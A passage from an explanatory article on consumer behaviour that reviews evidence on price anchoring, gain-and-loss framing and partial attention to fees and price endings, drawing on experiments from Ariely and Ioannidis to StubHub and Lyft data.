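With so many participants, this result is much harder to attribute to noise than the one from Bologna. Each extra euro on the dice added about 2 cents to the asking price, with a 95% confidence interval from −10 to 14 cents. Even the top of that range is well below the effect on the MBA students, who bid about 24 cents more per extra dollar for the ordinary wine and 32 cents more for the better one. Fudenberg's team found no more anchoring among buyers than among sellers, so the difference is probably not due to the Amsterdam students selling while the MBA students were buying.

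Later in the session, the students traded the wine in groups of two or eight, where they could see one another's offers, and then priced it again. Although their own dice rolls had not affected their prices, other people's offers did. Their prices moved towards those of the people they had traded with, and the typical distance from the group's average fell from €2.06 to €1.64. Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that students may have been copying one another or using the offers to estimate what the bottle cost in a shop.

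### Numbers that might mean something

To find out why some anchors work, Ioannidis and colleagues searched the 1,493 papers that cited the 2003 experiments for studies that measured anchoring with real purchases or payments. They sorted the resulting 19 studies by whether people could have taken the anchor as a hint about the price.

Ioannidis and his colleagues sorted the anchors into three groups. Some were plainly informative, such as a suggested payment. Others, which they called "questionable", came from a random source that the experimenters had not made completely clear. The questionable group included social security digits, because about a third of the participants in an earlier experiment by Chapman and Johnson said they thought the digits were informative. The remaining anchors were random, and every participant knew exactly how chance had produced them.

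The sorting is also relevant to an apparent conflict with Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*. They tried to explain why the Los Angeles students had behaved so differently from the MBA students. With 392 undergraduates, they compared social security digits with random numbers, and a classroom with a laboratory. They also varied the purpose they gave students for the exercise, and in one study gave each product its own anchor. The anchors clearly affected bids throughout, and none of the differences in procedure explained why earlier results had varied so much.

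The table gives the average price in the half of participants with high anchors, divided by the average in the half with low ones:

| Experiment | Source of the number | High ÷ low | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues, buying six products | Social security digits | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| Yoon and colleagues, buying products | Mostly digits or a number on a card | 1.30 | 0.62 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, buying products | Spreadsheet | 0.99 | 0.01 |
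| Fudenberg and colleagues, selling products | Spreadsheet | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ioannidis and colleagues, selling wine | Dice | 1.05 | 0.09 |

Overall, anchors that could pass as informative had a clear effect, while transparently random ones had none. The effect was larger for unfamiliar things, such as unpleasant noises, than for everyday goods. Ioannidis and his colleagues infer that anchors work because people are too gullible about information and treat an irrelevant number as though somebody had chosen it for a reason, not because merely seeing a number pulls their valuations towards it. On this view, a list price should stop influencing a shopper who learns that it was made up.

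The main weakness of this argument is that all the evidence on transparent anchors comes from two papers covering 660 students, nearly half of whom rolled the dice in Amsterdam. Ioannidis and his colleagues also sorted most of the other studies after the results had been published, and the label "questionable" leaves room for judgement. For example, Yoon and his colleagues told their students that the price would be "determined randomly", using a card they had received. Ioannidis and his colleagues counted this as questionable because the students didn't know how the experimenters had chosen the numbers on the card. That is a fair point, but a student who had read those instructions would have to be fairly suspicious to think the number was a clue.

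It is also unclear whether enough people believe the digits are informative. If only a third of the MBA students had believed this and the rest had ignored their digits, the believers would have had to raise their bids by 81 cents for every extra dollar in the anchor to produce the average effect of 27 cents. In Chapman and Johnson's second experiment, only 15% of people thought the digits were informative. Yoon and colleagues note that the believers followed the anchor more closely than other people in one of Chapman and Johnson's two experiments but not in the other.

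Gullibility also doesn't explain well why Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune affected people's guesses, since they had watched it spin. Perhaps factual guesses are easier to influence than prices for a familiar product, because people who have no idea of the answer will use anything available. A student who has bought wine before has at least some idea of what she would accept for a bottle.

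So gullibility probably explains some, but not all, of the difference between experiments. The dice result supports the narrower conclusion that people who see a number generated at random largely ignore it when they price something familiar. This gives shoppers little protection, because sellers have no reason to say that a number is random, and the prices shoppers see usually look as if someone worked them out.

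### A large average and several null results

These small and null effects seem to conflict with *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which combines 2,601 effects from the whole literature. The average effect size was 0.825 in the 1,280 comparisons between a high and a low anchor, and it stayed large after corrections for publication bias. If answers follow a bell curve, that means about 80% of people who see a high anchor give a higher answer than the average person who sees a low one.

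The effect varies greatly between studies, however. About 94% of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The 95% confidence interval is narrow, from 0.765 to 0.884, but it applies only to the average across studies, and the effect a seller gets from a particular anchor could fall well outside it.

Suppose nine out of ten experiments use an anchor that could be a hint and find an effect of 0.9, and one in ten uses dice and finds 0.1. The average is 0.82, which is a poor guide to what happens with dice. The real literature has a similar imbalance. Researchers have run many experiments with factual questions, such as the length of the Mississippi, but Yoon and colleagues could find only a handful of published studies of what people would pay for consumer products. When 36 groups of participants answered the classic factual questions again in a large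 replication project, the effect was even stronger than the original. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) pooled the experiments on willingness to pay and willingness to accept and found a more moderate effect on average.

The evidence is less clear on whether real money weakens anchoring. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis, reports that studies with incentives found smaller effects across the literature, but that incentives made little or no difference in the preregistered experiment with 1,968 people.

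The conflict may arise because studies with incentives also differ from other studies in other ways. If they more often use random numbers or ask about familiar goods, their effects would be smaller even without incentives. The preregistered experiment avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the incentives themselves.

"Incentives" can mean either a bonus for an accurate guess or a real purchase. A bonus can't help someone who has no idea how long a river is. But a real purchase makes a person consider what else she could do with the money, which she may know well. Experiments with accuracy bonuses therefore don't show that hypothetical prices are good enough for studying anchoring.

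### Numbers that people merely happen to see

In all the experiments described so far, people had to consider the number, usually by saying whether they would trade at that price. An *incidental anchor* is a number that merely appears nearby, such as the one on an athlete's shirt or in a product's name. If incidental anchors worked, a shop could make customers willing to pay more for wine by naming the shelf "Cellar 97".

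There is little reason to expect incidental anchors, such as a number in a product's name, to change what people actually pay. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports that the effects of such anchors were reduced or absent. In 2008, Critcher and Gilovich reported several experiments in which incidental numbers did affect people's estimates, including one with a smartphone called either the P17 or the P97. However, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, cites a much larger replication of one of these experiments that found no effect.

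The best evidence that anchors move real payments comes from an auction of classic cars, where the price of one car seemed to influence the bids for the next. The blog Replication Index calculates a small effect size, about 0.2, from the sales of 1,477 cars. The previous car's price was also hardly irrelevant, since bidders had just been paying attention to that car and its price may have given them some idea of how much others in the room were ready to spend.

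### Pay what you want

Outside the laboratory, the cleanest evidence on anchoring comes from sellers who let customers choose the price. Customers can follow a suggested amount or ignore it, and their choice determines what they actually pay. *Anchoring in payment* (Jung, Perfecto and Nelson, 2016) reports 16 such field studies with 21,997 people.

Anchors changed what people paid, but by much less than in most laboratory experiments. Ioannidis and his colleagues combined the payments from 14 of the comparisons and found that people who saw a high anchor paid about 13% more than people who saw a low one, an effect size of 0.14. If a museum's visitors paid an average of $4.00 after seeing a low suggested amount, they would pay about $4.52 after seeing a high one. The increase is still worthwhile because printing a different number on a sign costs nothing.

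Jung and colleagues also ran four hypothetical versions with 3,174 people. Here the effect was as large and as reliable as earlier research had led them to expect. So a cue that has a strong effect on what people say they would pay may have quite a weak one on what they do pay, at least for this type of anchor. (Two of their early studies found anchoring both with and without real money, so the difference is one of size and reliability.)

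The dollar distance between two anchors predicted their effect poorly. The number of people whose payments would normally fall between them mattered more. Suppose most museum visitors would pay between $1 and $10. Suggestions of $2 and $8 are only $6 apart, but most visitors' payments fall between them. Suggestions of $20 and $50 are five times as far apart, but hardly anyone would pay either amount, so visitors may ignore both. Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with products. This pattern doesn't explain the null result from Amsterdam, though, because the dice gave anchors from €0 to €9.90 and the students asked for about €6 on average.

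Low anchors also influenced payments more than high ones did, which fits the earlier finding that low anchors affect willingness to pay for longer. Anyone who suggests a price, such as a museum, may therefore lose more by suggesting too little than they could gain by suggesting a lot.

A suggested payment clearly conveys a recommendation, which visitors may reasonably take as what the museum needs or what other people give. When Jung and her colleagues added statements about what others paid or what people ought to pay, they detected no effect. Perhaps these statements added little because a suggested amount already conveys the recommendation. More precise amounts, which had strengthened anchoring in some laboratory studies, also made no difference. The studies don't show how much of the 13% comes from the recommendation and how much from the number.

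A field experiment that used a less meaningful number as the anchor found an even smaller effect. Alevy, Landry and List asked members of the public an anchoring question before selling them peanuts and collectible sports cards. Ioannidis and colleagues put the resulting difference between high and low anchors at only 6%.

### Tips, donations and credit card bills

The suggested tips on a taxi's payment screen are harder to ignore than a sign at a museum. In *Default Tips*, Haggag and Paci (2014) used data from more than 13 million taxi rides in New York. On some screens, the suggestions switched from fixed amounts to percentages once the fare reached $15, so passengers with fares just above that line saw higher suggestions than those just below it. Passengers just above the line tipped more on average for practically the same journey. However, the higher suggestions also led more passengers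 to leave no tip on their card.

Passengers can learn from these screens what tip is normal, and visitors to the city may have no other way of knowing. Pressing a button is also quicker than typing in an amount. The taxi data therefore measure the combined effect of the information, the convenience and the anchor, and the effect of the anchor alone could be much smaller.

A suggested donation can change what individuals give without raising more money. *Defaults and Donations* (Altmann, Falk and colleagues, 2019) varied the amount pre-filled on a charity donation website. Whatever the amount was, it became the most common donation. But some people gave more than they otherwise would have and others gave less, so the total hardly changed. Donors may well take the pre-filled amount as a recommendation, and leaving it alone is easier than changing it.

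The minimum payment on a credit card bill is the least a customer can pay without a penalty, not a suggested amount. Paying only the minimum is expensive. On a debt of $2,000 at 20% annual interest, a month's interest is about $33, so a minimum payment of $40 reduces the debt by only about $7.

Many people who pay the minimum have no more money, so the number is not an anchor for them. Keys and Wang (2019), in *Minimum Payments and Debt Paydown in Consumer Credit Cards*, separated them from people who do anchor on the minimum by looking at how payments changed when card companies changed their formulas for it. Consider a customer who was already paying $60 when her minimum went up from $40 to $50. Her $60 still covers the minimum, so if money were the only issue, she would have no reason to change her payment. If she now pays $70, she has probably been choosing her payment by adding a little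 to the minimum.

Keys and Wang found that customers regularly paid the minimum or close to it on 29% of accounts. They estimate that on at least 22% of these accounts, customers responded to changes in the minimum more than a shortage of money could explain. Among all accounts, including those on which customers usually paid more, the figure was 9%. Some of these customers may have taken the minimum as the bank's advice on how much to pay. But American bills must also show the monthly payment that would clear the debt in three years, which is much closer to advice. Customers switched to paying that amount on fewer than 1% of accounts.

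## Framing the same outcome as a gain or a loss

An anchor adds a number to an offer, whereas a framing effect needs only different wording. The best-known example involves no prices at all. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease that would probably kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read how many people each programme would save, and another group of 155 read how many would die:

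| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody (28%) |
| Lives lost | 400 people will die (22%) | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so both groups had the same two programmes to choose from. Yet most people avoided the gamble in the first version and took it in the second. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

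### How prospect theory explains it

The explanation begins with the *reference point*, the level against which people feel an outcome as a gain or a loss. The first wording suggests comparing each programme with 600 deaths, so every survivor is a gain, while the second suggests a comparison with no deaths, so every death is a loss. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, assumes that people value changes from a reference point rather than the final state.

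Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on these values. For a gain of *x* dollars and a loss of *x* dollars, their median estimates give

*v*(gain of *x*) = *x*^0.88

*v*(loss of *x*) = −2.25 × *x*^0.88

A gain of $100 therefore has a value of about 57.5, and a loss of $100 has a value of about −129.5. The units are arbitrary, but the loss feels 2.25 times as strong as the gain, a difference called *loss aversion*. The exponent of 0.88 makes each further dollar matter a little less than the one before, which is called *diminishing sensitivity*. Going from $10 to $20 feels like a bigger change than going from $110 to $120.

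These estimates come from 25 graduate students, who each received a flat $25 for three sessions and didn't play the gambles for real. The formula is also only approximate. To accept an even chance of losing $100, students typically wanted an even chance of winning $202, while the formula implies they would want more than $250.

The estimates are for money and may not hold for lives, but they show how prospect theory can explain choices in the disease problem. Saving 200 people has 38% of the value of saving 600, so it is better than a one-third chance of saving them all. Losing 400 people is 70% as bad as losing 600, so it is worse than a two-thirds chance of losing them all. Both margins are narrow, but in the theory people also don't weigh outcomes exactly by their probabilities. In the 1992 estimates, they treat a two-thirds chance of a loss as if it were only about 56%, which makes the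 gamble on deaths considerably more attractive.

The loss-aversion multiplier of 2.25 applies to both options in the version about deaths, so it cancels out and doesn't affect the choice. The disease problem is evidence of diminishing sensitivity and distorted probabilities, and people would choose the same way if losses felt no stronger than gains.

### Framing effects with real payments

Nothing depended on the answers to the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman also tested gambles in which framing could cost people money. They gave 150 students two decisions to make together:

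- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

In the two decisions, 73% of students avoided the risk in the first and took it in the second, while only 3% did the reverse. But the popular combination gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The reverse combination offers the same odds of winning $250 or losing $750, so students who chose it would be $10 better off whether they won or lost. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined gambles to another 86 students, all of them chose the better one.

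They then repeated the two separate decisions with 126 people, using one-fiftieth of the original amounts and letting one person in ten play for real money. Even so, 60% of people chose the worse pair and only 6% chose the better one. The stakes were tiny, but this result is much stronger evidence of a bad choice than the disease problem, where neither answer is wrong.

In another of their experiments, one person in ten again played for real money, and only the description of the odds changed. In one version, players had a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where they would get either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. They had to choose before the first stage, and 74% chose the $30. When Tversky and Kahneman described the same choice to other players as a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, only 42% chose the $30. The two-stage version made the $30 look certain, although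 players would probably never reach the second stage. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the same illusion can make insurance more appealing. A policy that covers fire but not flood looks like complete protection if the buyer thinks only about fire.

### Framing a feature or a consequence

The disease problem is an example of *risky choice framing*, in which the wording affects whether people gamble. In *attribute framing*, the wording describes a single feature of a product, as when a shop labels minced beef "75% lean" or "25% fat". Since the beef involves no gamble, diminishing sensitivity can't explain why people might prefer one label. A simpler explanation is that "lean" brings pleasant things to mind and "fat" does not. In a 1988 experiment by Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth, people rated beef more favourably when it was labelled 75% lean, but the difference was smaller among those who had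 tasted it. The experiment only collected ratings, so it doesn't show how much more people would have paid.

*Goal framing* means recommending an action by describing either what people gain by doing it or what they lose by not doing it. Gächter, Orzen and colleagues (2007), in *Are Experimental Economists Prone to Framing Effects?*, tested it on 120 people who had submitted papers to an economics conference and didn't know they were in an experiment. Registering by 10 July cost $50 less for everyone. Half received an email that mentioned a "discounted" fee for early registration, and the other half received one that mentioned a "penalty" for late registration.

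Overall, 82% registered early after the discount email and 86% after the penalty email, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among PhD students, the figures were 67% and 93%, while senior researchers showed no clear difference. The student result (p = 0.045) rests on 45 people, 18 of whom saw the discount wording. Six of those 18 registered late, and the effect would have disappeared if a few students had decided differently. The study is better evidence that framing had little influence on senior researchers than that it had a large influence on students.

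An earlier field experiment, which Gächter and colleagues cite as a rare example, had clearer results. In 1995, Yoav Ganzach and Nili Karsahi reported on messages sent to credit card customers who had not been using their cards. More than twice as many customers started using the card when the message described what they lost by not using it as when it described what they would gain by using it. The card company measured actual card use, so this is one of the few cases where a loss frame demonstrably changed spending.

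### Which effects replicate

The disease problem has replicated reliably, with a smaller effect. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, gave it to 6,271 people in 36 samples. The effect size was 0.60, or a gap of nearly 30 percentage points between the two wordings, compared with 1.13 and 50 points in Tversky and Kahneman's original study. The difference was statistically significant in 86% of the samples, many of which were small enough to miss a real effect of this size. The effect did not detectably differ between participants in the United States and elsewhere, or between those in a laboratory and online. Otterbring and colleagues later found the effect with real diseases as well as hypothetical ones, according to FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, a record of attempts to repeat the 1981 experiments.

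The results behind prospect theory have also been replicated. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Ruggeri's team gave 17 of the 20 questions from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original argument relied on comparing answers to pairs of questions, and 12 of the 13 comparisons gave the same result as before. In every country, people chose differently when a money gamble mentioned losses instead of gains. But 77% of the effects in individual countries were smaller than in 1979, and the gambles were again hypothetical.

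The weakest results concerned the *reflection effect*, the tendency to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. One comparison that tested it replicated in only 16% of countries, largely because people had no clear preference between the options. It is a little surprising that the disease problem replicates so well, since it depends on the same tendency.

None of these large projects tested attribute framing or goal framing. The replications therefore give much stronger support to the claim that wording affects choices about hypothetical gambles than to the claim that it helps sell beef or credit cards.

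### Discounts, surcharges and former prices

A shop that charges $100 for cash and $103 for a card can call the difference a cash discount or a card surcharge. Calling it a surcharge makes $100 seem the normal price, so a customer who uses a card loses $3. Calling it a discount makes $103 seem the normal price, so the same customer only misses a $3 gain. By the 1992 estimates, the loss has a value of −5.9 and the missed gain a value of 2.6. Tversky and Kahneman repeat the economist Richard Thaler's observation that card industry representatives asked for the difference to be called a discount. They evidently expected the wording to matter, but their request doesn't measure how customers responded.

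The closest evidence from real shops comes from *Can Small Incentives Have Large Effects?* (Homonoff, 2018), which compared a 5-cent tax on disposable bags with a 5-cent bonus for bringing a reusable one. Either way, a shopper who brought a bag was 5 cents better off than one who took a disposable bag. The tax reduced the share of shoppers using disposable bags by 42 percentage points in Montgomery County, according to the American Economic Association. In stores offering the bonus, 82% of shoppers used disposable bags, compared with 84% in stores with no incentive.

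This difference is probably too big for loss aversion alone to explain. If a 5-cent loss feels like an 11-cent gain, the tax should have worked about as well as an 11-cent bonus. That could explain the result only if a great many shoppers would bring a bag for 11 cents but not for 5. Other differences between the policies may have contributed. Shoppers may take a tax as a sign that using a disposable bag is wrong, and they may notice a new charge more readily than a small reward. Homonoff also points out that shoppers had not paid for bags before.

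Former prices also affect the reference point. Compared with a list price of $250, paying $190 for the vacuum cleaner feels like a gain of $60, with a value of 37. Compared with last week's $115, it would feel like a loss of $75, with a value of −101. A list price can make a price increase more acceptable, but the Amazon sales data can't show that the reference point is the reason, because a list price is also an anchor and a possible sign of quality.

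People also judge a saving relative to the price of the item. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine buying a jacket and a calculator for $140 in total, and learning that another branch, 20 minutes' drive away, sold the calculator for $5 less. When the calculator cost $15, 68% would make the trip. When it cost $125, only 29% would, although the drive saved the same $5 from the same total. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this with 7,228 people, new products and updated prices, and found that 49% would make the trip for the cheaper item and 32% for the more expensive one.

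Diminishing sensitivity predicts the direction of this effect. With the 1992 exponent, however, saving $5 on a $15 calculator should feel only about a third bigger than saving $5 on a $125 one. So either many people were nearly undecided about making the drive, or they thought of the saving as a percentage of the price.

Both calculator experiments were hypothetical, but market prices show a similar pattern. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study by Pratt, Wise and Zeckhauser of how prices for the same product vary between stores. When one product cost twice as much as another on average, the spread of its prices was 1.86 times as wide. If shoppers worked equally hard to save a dollar on everything, the spread should not grow like this. They apparently make little more effort to save $15 on a $150 purchase than $5 on a $50 one, so sellers of expensive goods can charge further above the going price.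 The evidence is indirect, since stores' costs may also differ more for expensive goods.

### A yearly price as pennies a day

A charity that wants $365 a year can ask for "just $1 a day". Prospect theory doesn't clearly predict that this will help. Under the theory's 1992 formula, one loss of $365 has a value of about −405, but 365 separate losses of $1 add up to about −821. Someone who felt each daily payment as a separate loss would find the daily version about twice as painful as a single payment.

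The daily wording can help only if people don't add up the payments. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people usually consider only the direct consequences of a choice, since this is easier than considering everything connected with it. A person who thinks about a single day compares $1 with things that cost about $1, such as a snack, so the payment seems trivial.

Much of the early evidence for this effect came from hypothetical requests, but at least one large field experiment used real money. Hal Hershfield, Stephen Shu and Shlomo Benartzi (2020) offered new users of a savings app a programme of regular deposits. About four times as many signed up when the offer was $5 a day as when it was $150 a month. The users were saving, not spending, so the effect on a subscription or an insurance policy could be quite different.

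### Whether the wording is a useful hint

Framing effects seem irrational only if the two descriptions mean the same thing to the person who hears them. David Mandel argued that they do not in the disease problem, because people may understand "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The certain programme would then be better in the first version than in the second, and people would be right to change their choice.

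Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose the certain programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 26% when they were described as deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, but the reduction in the gap was not statistically significant. In *Exactly* (2013), Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the procedure with about two and a half times as many people and found a strong framing effect. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using "exactly" in his classes for years. Among his 250 most recent students, 63% chose the certain programme in one version and 25% in the other.

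Omissions from the description may matter more than whether it is worded as a gain or a loss. The description of the certain programme mentions the 200 survivors but not the 400 deaths, while the description of the risky one gives both possible results. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021) reports that leaving out parts of the risky option's description can remove the framing effect or enlarge it. Prospect theory doesn't easily explain this, because it gives saving nobody a value of zero whether or not the description mentions it. People may be reacting to the contrast between saving some and saving none, rather than to the numbers.

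Speakers can also imply a recommendation through their choice of words. A surgeon who quotes the survival rate probably favours the operation, and a conference organiser who writes "penalty" probably wants people to register early. A patient who doesn't know the field may be wise to follow the surgeon's implied advice. Implied advice could explain part of the effect of the bag tax and much of the effect of attribute framing.

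But treating the frame as a hint can't explain why people chose the dominated pair of gambles. They knew every amount and probability, and no recommendation could have made it sensible to give up $10 in every outcome. A hint is also useful only when the speaker shares the listener's goals. The surgeon usually does, but the seller of beef chooses "75% lean" because it sells beef. Treating such wording as advice is a reasonable habit, but it can mislead a shopper.

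### How much stronger losses are than gains

Critics of loss aversion argue that researchers have treated a result that depends on circumstances as a general law. Some of the behaviour attributed to loss aversion could come from a preference for leaving things as they are. Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart (2015) found that loss aversion depends on the other gambles in the experiment. It appeared when possible gains ranged up to twice the size of possible losses, disappeared when the ranges were equal, and reversed when losses covered the wider range. Ruggeri doesn't settle the matter, since the 1979 questions were not designed to separate loss aversion from a preference for the status quo.

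The 1992 experiment gives good evidence that people's choices reflect more than a general dislike of risk. Tversky and Kahneman started with an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50, then raised the loss to $50 and asked how large the win would have to be to make up for it. The typical answer was $112, so students wanted $62 more in winnings for $30 more in losses. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to every amount, which kept the gaps between the amounts the same but removed any possibility of a loss. The students now wanted only $29 more in the better outcome to make up for $30 less in the worse one. In a second pair of questions, removing the possibility of a loss reduced the extra amount they wanted for each dollar given up from $2.01 to $1.35.

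The average across many studies is also close to the original figure. Alexander Brown, Taisuke Imai and colleagues (2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that losses counted a little under twice as much as equal gains. But this average can't refute Walasek and Stewart, because many experiments offer larger gains than losses, the condition in which they found loss aversion.

This dispute matters most for discounts and surcharges. If a $3 loss and a $3 gain felt equally strong, the card industry would, on this theory, have had no reason to care about the label, but the disease problem would be unaffected. Tversky and Kahneman themselves thought that people don't normally feel the cost of a purchase as a loss. Someone buying a car, for example, judges the deal as a whole against what similar cars cost. A customer who expects to pay $103 should therefore feel no loss at $103,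 and a surcharge will hurt only if something, such as a sign showing the cash price, has led her to expect $100.

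## Fees, price endings and other parts of a price that buyers overlook

A card surcharge can put customers off only if they notice it. Sellers may gain more from the parts of a price that customers only half notice, such as a tax added at the till, a fee on the last page of a website, or the 99 cents in $4.99. Economists model this as *partial attention*:

perceived price = visible part + (1 − θ) × less visible part

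Here θ (theta) is the share of the less visible part of the price that buyers ignore. At θ = 0 they count the whole price, and at θ = 1 they count only the visible part. A value of 0.5 could mean that every buyer counts half of a fee, or that half of buyers count all of it and the rest ignore it. Total sales figures usually don't show which is true.

Suppose a ticket costs $80 plus a $20 fee, and buyers notice only half of the fee (θ = 0.5). They perceive a price of $90, so someone who values the ticket at $95 buys it, pays $100 and loses $5. Someone who values it at $120 would have bought it anyway, and someone who values it at $85 still doesn't buy it. Only people who value the ticket at between $90 and $100 buy it by mistake, and none of them loses more than $10. If the seller raises the fee to $40, the total is $120 but buyers perceive $100.

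### A tax that shoppers know about but leave out

Most American shops display prices without sales tax and add it at the register. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, tested whether shoppers take the tax into account. In early 2006, at a Northern California supermarket where the tax was 7.375%, they added a second tag showing the price with tax below the usual tag for about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants. The chain's managers expected the new tags to reduce sales, so they allowed them for only three weeks and excluded their best-selling product groups.

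Sales did fall. Compared with other toiletries in the same shop and with toiletries in two other shops, the tagged products sold 2.2 fewer units a week in each category, from a base of 29, a drop of 7.6%. Shoppers who already counted the tax had no reason to react to the tags. If nobody had counted it, the tags should have worked like a price rise of 7.375%. Chetty and his colleagues estimated that each 1% rise in price reduced sales of these products by 1.59%, so the drop would have been about 11.7%. The actual drop was 65% of that, which makes θ about 0.65. (The paper uses θ for the share that shoppers notice, so it reports 0.35.)

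One shop over three weeks provides little data, and the 750 new tags could have put people off for other reasons. The team ran the same calculation thousands of times on shops, weeks and products where nothing had changed, and about 7% of these placebo tests showed an equally large drop in the quantity sold.

Their second test used beer sales across the United States from 1970 to 2003. Beer carries an excise tax, which is included in the shelf price, and in most states a sales tax, which is added at the register. An excise increase that added 1% to the price reduced consumption by 0.87%, while an equivalent sales tax increase reduced it by only 0.20%. Sales tax also raises the price of many other goods, so it gives people less reason to switch away from beer. Adjusting for this raised the sales tax figure to 0.33%, which implies that drinkers ignored about 62% of the sales tax. The difference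 between the two taxes persisted over three years. This wasn't an experiment, because states chose when to raise their taxes, but unfamiliar price tags couldn't have affected the result.

Ignorance of the tax can't explain much of this, because people knew about it but didn't think to add it. In a survey of grocery shoppers, the median person correctly said whether sales tax applied for seven of eight products. Chetty and colleagues also showed students a photograph of products with ordinary price tags and asked what the total would be at the register. Only 18% came within 25 cents of the right answer, compared with 75% when the tags included the tax.

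### Ticket fees that appear at the checkout

Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020), in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, analysed an experiment with several million visitors to StubHub, a website for reselling event tickets. StubHub had been including its fees, roughly 15% of the ticket price, in the prices it listed. For about ten days in August 2015, it showed half of its American visitors the fees only at checkout.

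Visitors who saw the fees late spent almost 21% more. They were 14% more likely to buy at least once, and those who bought spent 5.4% more on average. They didn't buy more seats (if anything, slightly fewer), but they bought better ones and were especially likely to choose the front four rows. The team calculates that these more expensive purchases account for at least 28% of the extra revenue. The true share is probably higher, because showing fees late also led some people to buy who otherwise wouldn't have, and they probably chose cheaper tickets, which lowered the average.

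When ticket listings leave out a percentage fee, they understate how much more a better seat costs. With a 15% fee, moving from a $100 seat to a $200 one costs an extra $115, but the listings show a difference of $100.

Partial attention can't be the whole explanation, since everyone saw the full price before paying. Visitors who had not yet seen the fees were 19% more likely to select a ticket, but only 19% of those who reached the final page bought, compared with 33% of visitors who had seen the total all along. Many people evidently noticed the fee and left. Others may have stayed because they already thought of the seat as theirs, or because they didn't want to search again through listings that also left out the fees.

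Blake and colleagues discuss a study in which a large German cinema hid its surcharge for 3D films until checkout. The study covered more than 34,000 online customers and found no net effect on sales. More people started to buy, but more also gave up when they saw the full price. Someone who has already picked a film has few other prices to compare, which may be why hiding the surcharge had less effect there than on StubHub.

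Showing fees late raised spending by 22% among new visitors and still raised it by 15% among those who had visited at least ten times before. An earlier StubHub experiment, in 2012, had a similar result. StubHub showed total prices for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches, chosen at random, and visitors were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for those matches. The difference is only borderline significant (p = 0.076), but randomizing by match avoided a weakness of the 2015 experiment, in which someone who switched from a phone to a laptop could end up in both groups.

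After the 2015 experiment, StubHub switched its whole site to showing fees late in the purchase. Ten years later, federal rules made American ticket sites show the total upfront. According to Newsio's *FTC change to all-in, transparent ticket pricing has leveled the playing field* (2025), StubHub's chief executive told CNBC that states that already had such rules had seen a one-time drop of about 10%. This figure is rough, but it is close to what the experiment would predict. If showing fees late makes visitors 14% more likely to buy, going back to upfront prices should reduce the number of buyers by about 12%.

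### Postage in online auctions

In an auction, bidders can offset the postage by bidding less. Someone who would pay $12 in total for a CD should bid no more than $8 if postage is $4. If she ignores half of the postage, she will bid up to $10 and may pay $14 in total.

Morgan and Hossain (2005), in *A test of the revenue equivalence theorem using field experiments on ebay*, sold 40 music CDs and 40 Xbox games in 80 eBay auctions. They kept the minimum total price the same but divided it differently between the opening bid and the postage. An $8 minimum could be a $6 opening bid with $2 postage, or the other way round. A later version of the paper, *plus shipping and handling*, reports that high postage with a low opening bid attracted more bidders and more revenue, as long as the postage wasn't excessive. With an $8 minimum, the split made no consistent difference for the CDs, where $8 was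 more than half of the retail price, but the effect remained for the Xbox games, where it was less than 30%.

Eighty auctions is a small sample, and a low opening bid could attract bidders even if they fully account for postage. The experiment therefore shows that splitting the price can earn sellers more, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from overlooked postage.

### Why $4.99 seems much less than $5.00

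*Left-digit bias* is the tendency to pay more attention to the first digits of a number than to the rest, so that $4.99 seems closer to $4 than it is. In the partial-attention formula, the dollars are the visible part and the cents the less visible part. If θ is 0.5, $4.99 feels like about $4.50 and $5.00 feels like $5.00, so the one-cent difference feels like about 50 cents.

The clearest evidence that buyers overlook price endings comes from the ride-hailing company Lyft. In *Left-Digit Bias at Lyft* (2023), List, Muir and colleagues examined more than 600 million occasions in 2019 when someone opened the app and saw a fare. Lyft's software set fares without regard to their endings, so fares of $10.99 and $11.00 were about equally common. Riders accepted between 50.1% and 50.4% of offers at each fare from $10.96 to $10.99. At $11.00 the figure dropped to 48.7%, and it stayed there through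 $11.03. A similar drop appeared at every dollar mark.

To estimate θ, List and his colleagues compared these drops with the effect of an extra dollar, which they could measure because Lyft randomly varied some fares. For example, if an extra dollar reduces acceptance by 3 percentage points and the cent from $10.99 to $11.00 reduces it by 1.5, θ is 0.5. They found a θ of roughly 0.5 for both frequent and occasional riders.

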